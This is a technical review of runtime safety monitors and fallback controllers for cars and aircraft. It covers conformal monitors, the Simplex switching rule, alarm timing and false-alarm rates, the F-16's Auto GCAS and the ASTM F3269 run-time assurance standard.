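Test-time adaptation adjusts a network for each new input without using labels. Mao and colleagues apply it to the evaluator that labels their forecast images as safe or unsafe. The program makes several altered copies of an image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's probabilities over the copies. It then adjusts the network slightly to move this average closer to 0 or 1, and uses the adjusted network to label the original image.

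To test this, they labelled 500 strongly distorted forecast images by hand for each system. The table gives the missed-alarm rates.

| System | Distorted, before | Distorted, after | Normal, before | Normal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 52.78% | 7.07% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Cart pole | 21.51% | 16.72% | 0.53% | 1.34% |
| Donkey car | 18.25% | 9.15% | 2.69% | 3.21% |

The racing car's large improvement did not come simply from labelling more images unsafe. If half of its distorted images were unsafe, the reported F1 scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 28% before the improvement and 26% after.

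The distortions came from the forecasting network, so the test doesn't show how well the evaluator would work in rain or during an unfamiliar manoeuvre. The adjustment also favours confident predictions, whether or not they are right. For example, if predictions for the copies of an unsafe image average 60% "safe", the adjustment pushes the network further towards the wrong answer.

Mao and colleagues rely on their conformal intervals to handle unfamiliar manoeuvres, expecting the intervals to widen when the predictor is uncertain. But every prediction in a bin gets an interval of the same width, so if the network confidently predicts a 95% chance of safety in a situation it has never seen, the interval is as narrow as it would be for the same prediction in a familiar situation.

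### Unfamiliar input and danger

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, whether or not the system will reach an unsafe state. Lin and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, changing the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each combination. Under many of the new settings, the trajectories were very unlikely given the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright with a good margin. It coped with changes in mass, but did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. A detector that treated every unfamiliar trajectory as dangerous would have raised many false alarms.

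Inputs that resemble the training data can also be dangerous. A car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road with an obstacle 10 m ahead will crash, even if the training data contain thousands of such cases.

A detector can still warn that the calibration may no longer apply. If the detector recognises a wet road, the monitor can switch to a bound calibrated on wet stops or, if there is none, assume weaker braking. It can do this before the first wet stop, whereas adaptive conformal prediction has to wait for a miss.

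## Alarms, fallback manoeuvres and use in aircraft and cars

An alarm prevents a crash only if something acts on it in time. In the Simplex architecture, an alarm triggers a switch from a capable but unverified controller to a simpler fallback controller. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Sha, who called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity".

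### The switching rule

Let R be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe from then on. If a car's fallback is full braking, R contains every gap larger than v²/12. At each check, the monitor applies this rule:

1. Compute every state the system could be in if the switch waited until the next check and the fallback then took over after the usual delay. Allow for every command that the capable controller might give in the meantime.
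2. If all these states are in R, and the system can't pass through the unsafe set on the way, leave the capable controller in charge.
3. Otherwise, switch to the fallback now.

If the first check passes, any later check that fails comes right after one that passed, so the system will still be in R when the fallback takes over. The monitor doesn't have to detect whether the capable controller is making a mistake.

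The argument depends on R being correct. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop. A fallback that takes over at 40 m is then too late, although the monitor followed the rule.

Whether a fallback is safe can also depend on where the vehicle is. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a feasibility study by the German Aerospace Center for a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses a geofence, the system ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. The geofence has to be far enough from populated areas that the drone comes down before reaching one.

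### How early the alarm must come

Suppose that the car's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the sensors take 0.1 seconds to deliver a measurement, the computation takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to reach full force. If a danger arises just after a check, half a second passes before the car brakes fully. With a total delay t, a speed v and a weakest braking deceleration a, the monitor needs

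gap at the alarm = v·t + v²/(2a)

warning time = t + v/(2a)

The warning time is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its speed. With t = 0.5 s and a = 6 m/s², the formulas give:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Gap needed | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m | 1.3 s |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | 2.2 s |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m | 3.0 s |

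If a car is travelling at 20 m/s, a monitor that predicts two seconds ahead, assuming constant speed, would raise its alarm 40 m from the obstacle. With the weakest brakes, the car would still hit it at 6.3 m/s.

The switching rule also has to allow for a controller that accelerates during the delay. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the car would reach 21 m/s before braking and need a gap of 47 m. If a human driver has to respond to the alarm and takes one second, the car needs about 20 m more.

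### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor misses 5% of dangerous runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 safe runs, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real.

Even if the monitor caught every dangerous run, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

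A false alarm can itself cause a crash. Suppose a car makes a needless emergency stop from 20 m/s, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but one second later. The second car travels 20 m farther, so it hits the first if the gap between them was less than 20 m. If more than one needless stop in 53 caused a collision, the monitor in the example would cause more collisions than it prevented.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more dangerous runs. The table compares the sensitive monitor with one that catches only 80% of dangerous runs but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It assumes that the fallback always works after a real alarm and that one in 100 needless stops causes a collision.

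| In 100,000 runs | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs missed | 5 | 20 |
| Needless stops | 4,995 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 44% |
| Total collisions | 55 | 21 |

The less sensitive monitor is safer here, although it misses four times as many dangers. The sensitive one makes more needless stops, and some of those cause collisions. An engineer therefore can't choose the threshold from the miss rate alone.

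A gentler fallback would do less harm when an alarm is false, but it has to start earlier. Braking to a stop from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² requires a gap of 76.7 m, including the half-second delay. Many situations that look dangerous at that distance will still resolve without intervention.

Monitors that reject uncertain predictions need a rule for what to do after a rejection. With ten checks a second, a rejection rate of 1% means six rejections a minute on average, too many to make an emergency stop each time. The monitor could wait for three rejections in a row, but this takes another 0.2 seconds, which adds 4 m to the gap needed at 20 m/s. It could also run a slower reachability calculation, if there is time.

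### A monitor for test pilots

Test pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown, and they need to know when to abort a manoeuvre. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, researchers from Stanford University and the US Air Force simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot commands the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. They varied the aircraft's parameters at random between runs and counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

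The monitor works in three stages:

1. A linear model takes the last three measurements, 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. Each measurement contains six quantities, including the roll rate, the sideways acceleration and the rudder position.
2. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares this prediction with stored examples. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
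3. A conformal step sets the alarm threshold. It scores each of the 50 unsafe examples against the others and sorts the scores. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest, and the monitor raises an alarm at any score up to that value.

The monitor also shows the pilot a p-value, which rises as the predicted state looks more like the unsafe examples. The researchers fitted the linear model only to safe runs, so they could use all 50 unsafe runs for the classifier and its calibration.

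They repeated the experiment with ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested the monitors on 500 runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than a rule based on the current sideways acceleration and than versions of the monitor without the prediction step. It did not beat a simpler rule that applied the same conformal step to the predicted sideways acceleration. The researchers argue that the classifier would be more useful for requirements that are hard to write as a formula, such as limits on structural loads, but they have not yet tested it on any.

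The experiment measured whether the alarm came 0.25 seconds before the violation. It did not test whether a pilot could then prevent the violation, and a person needs about 0.25 seconds just to react to a simple, expected signal. A longer warning would give the pilot more time but would require predicting further ahead, which is usually less accurate.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The US Air Force has used a monitor with an automatic fallback on F-16 fighters since 2014. This system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness, become disoriented or stopped paying attention to the ground.

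Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow during an automatic recovery and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard elevation database. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches this profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override the recovery.

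This is close to the Simplex rule, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The monitor only checks whether the recovery would still work, so it does not need to predict what the pilot intends. A pilot can dive steeply towards a target without triggering it, as long as enough height remains to pull up. However, the published descriptions mention a single predicted path and a buffer above the terrain, whereas a reachable set would cover every path the aircraft might take.

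Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the Air Force ranks the system's requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because a system that interferes with normal flying could cause accidents, and pilots might switch it off. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) precisely defines a recovery that does not interfere. Its path must come close to the terrain buffer without entering it, and at least one control must reach its limit before the closest approach, since a recovery that could have been gentler started too early.

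Shapiro also reports that the development tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of recoveries fail. But the test team planned the manoeuvres, and an unconscious pilot may leave the aircraft in a state that nobody tested.

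In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g over the south-western United States. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor called on him to recover. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright when he woke up and pulled on the controls.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy also plans to install it on two carrier aircraft, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

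Counting saves requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered without an automatic manoeuvre. The F-22's version of the system is simpler because it uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain profile.

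Twelve successful recoveries are too few to tell how often the system fails. Even if it had never failed in service, twelve recoveries would only be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 22%. Lockheed Martin, Thuloweit and Shapiro do not report how many needless recoveries have occurred in service, or how many equipped aircraft have still hit the ground.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

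More detailed figures exist for a version that NASA designed for small aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues tested it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with a model of the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane (*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, 2025).

A small aeroplane often can't climb fast enough to clear a mountain, so the monitor needs more than one escape route. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* explains how an open design of this kind works:

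1. Predict three escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right.
2. For each point on each path, find the highest terrain within a circle whose radius reflects the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Add a vertical buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the position, the prediction, the terrain data and the timing.
4. Mark a path as blocked if any point falls below the terrain plus the buffer.
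5. When the last open path becomes blocked, fly that one.

The buffer makes the last step possible because the chosen path has only just become blocked and normally still clears the ground itself.

Hook and colleagues simulated more than 60,000 situations. The system prevented a ground collision in 98.45% of those where it was needed. Many of the failures occurred near the aircraft's stalling speed and in steep mountains, where there may be no escape path. The success rate was lower for left turns (96.61%) than for right turns (98.78%). The researchers had already found that the predicted path was less accurate for left turns, so the monitor may have misjudged when the fallback would still work.

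The monitor's false alarms were measured on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, mostly near an airport in Los Angeles. In 34.05% of the flights, it would have taken over at least once without need. Most of these interventions were close to airports, where pilots descend towards the ground on purpose. The system already ignores alarms in zones around runways. In one month's data, ignoring them raised the share of flights without an intervention from 40% to 66%, but the system would still have intervened about twice per flight hour.

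If one flight in 100,000 were heading for the ground, the system would intervene needlessly on about 34,000 flights for each flight that needed it. The true rate may be lower than 34%, because the recordings contained only about one position per second and the researchers had to estimate bank angle without wind data. Even so, they conclude that this version needs further tuning. They also cite Swihart and colleagues, who found that pilots soon ignored manual ground warnings or switched them off because so many were false.

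### A standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for this combination of monitor, switch and fallback. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out how to build it, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an international standards organisation, published the first edition in 2017.

F3269 distinguishes two limits. The outer limit bounds the safe states, and crossing it means the system has failed. The inner limit is the threshold at which the monitor triggers the fallback. The recovery region lies between them and must be wide enough for the whole recovery. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For the car at 20 m/s, the outer limit is a gap of zero and the inner limit is a gap of 43.3 m.

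The designer must also work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (states covered by at least one fallback) ∩ (states covered by at least one monitor)

For example, if a drone's position monitor works at any height but its parachute needs 50 m to open, the coverage starts at 50 m. The drone therefore cannot rely on this protection during take-off and landing. The formula doesn't record which monitor can trigger which fallback, so Nagarajan and colleagues add the requirement that the monitor at each point be able to trigger a suitable fallback.

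F3269 recommends, but does not require, setting the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate is acceptable. Each aircraft's specification defines the acceptable rate. F3269 also recommends preventing rapid switching between the main controller and the fallback. A car could do this by returning control to the main controller only when the gap is clearly larger than the one that triggered the alarm.

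The standard makes learned monitors difficult to use. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components need the same level of assurance that the unverified function would have needed. A neural network used as the monitor would also have to meet this level, but developers add monitors because complex software is hard to assure to that level. A developer could let the neural network trigger early, gentle responses and leave the emergency decision to a simpler check.

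### Where the evidence comes from

ASTM notes that engineers have adapted ground collision avoidance to both small and large unmanned aircraft, though this does not show that these aircraft routinely use it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller and a human safety pilot as its fallback.

The published work does not establish whether self-driving cars now in service use reachable sets. Althoff and Dolan's Cadillac was a research vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published a formula for safe distances, but readers can't tell from it alone what software runs in a particular car. A developer would have to disclose the bounds it assumes, the fallback it uses and how often the check intervenes.

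The main tests of runtime monitors fall into five settings:

| Setting | Examples | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Neural Predictive Monitoring; Lindemann and colleagues' STL monitors; *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* | Predictions, usually with exact knowledge of the state |
| Recordings of real traffic or flights | Hoxha and colleagues' traffic scenes; Hook and colleagues' Cessna flights | Verdicts and alarms that nobody acted on |
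| Small laboratory vehicles | Mao and colleagues' donkey car | Predictions from real camera images |
| Full-size vehicles | Althoff and Dolan's Cadillac; the F-16 test flights | Decisions that controlled the vehicle, in planned manoeuvres |
| Routine service | Auto GCAS | Recoveries in unplanned emergencies |

The conformal monitors in the table all belong to the first three settings, where no alarm triggered a fallback on a real vehicle. The Cadillac's monitor used guaranteed reachable sets to select the plan the car followed, but the obstacle and the other cars were simulated. Auto GCAS is the only system with a record in unplanned emergencies, and it can look up terrain in a database because terrain hardly changes between flights. A car's monitor can't rely on a database alone because it also has to predict how other road users will move.
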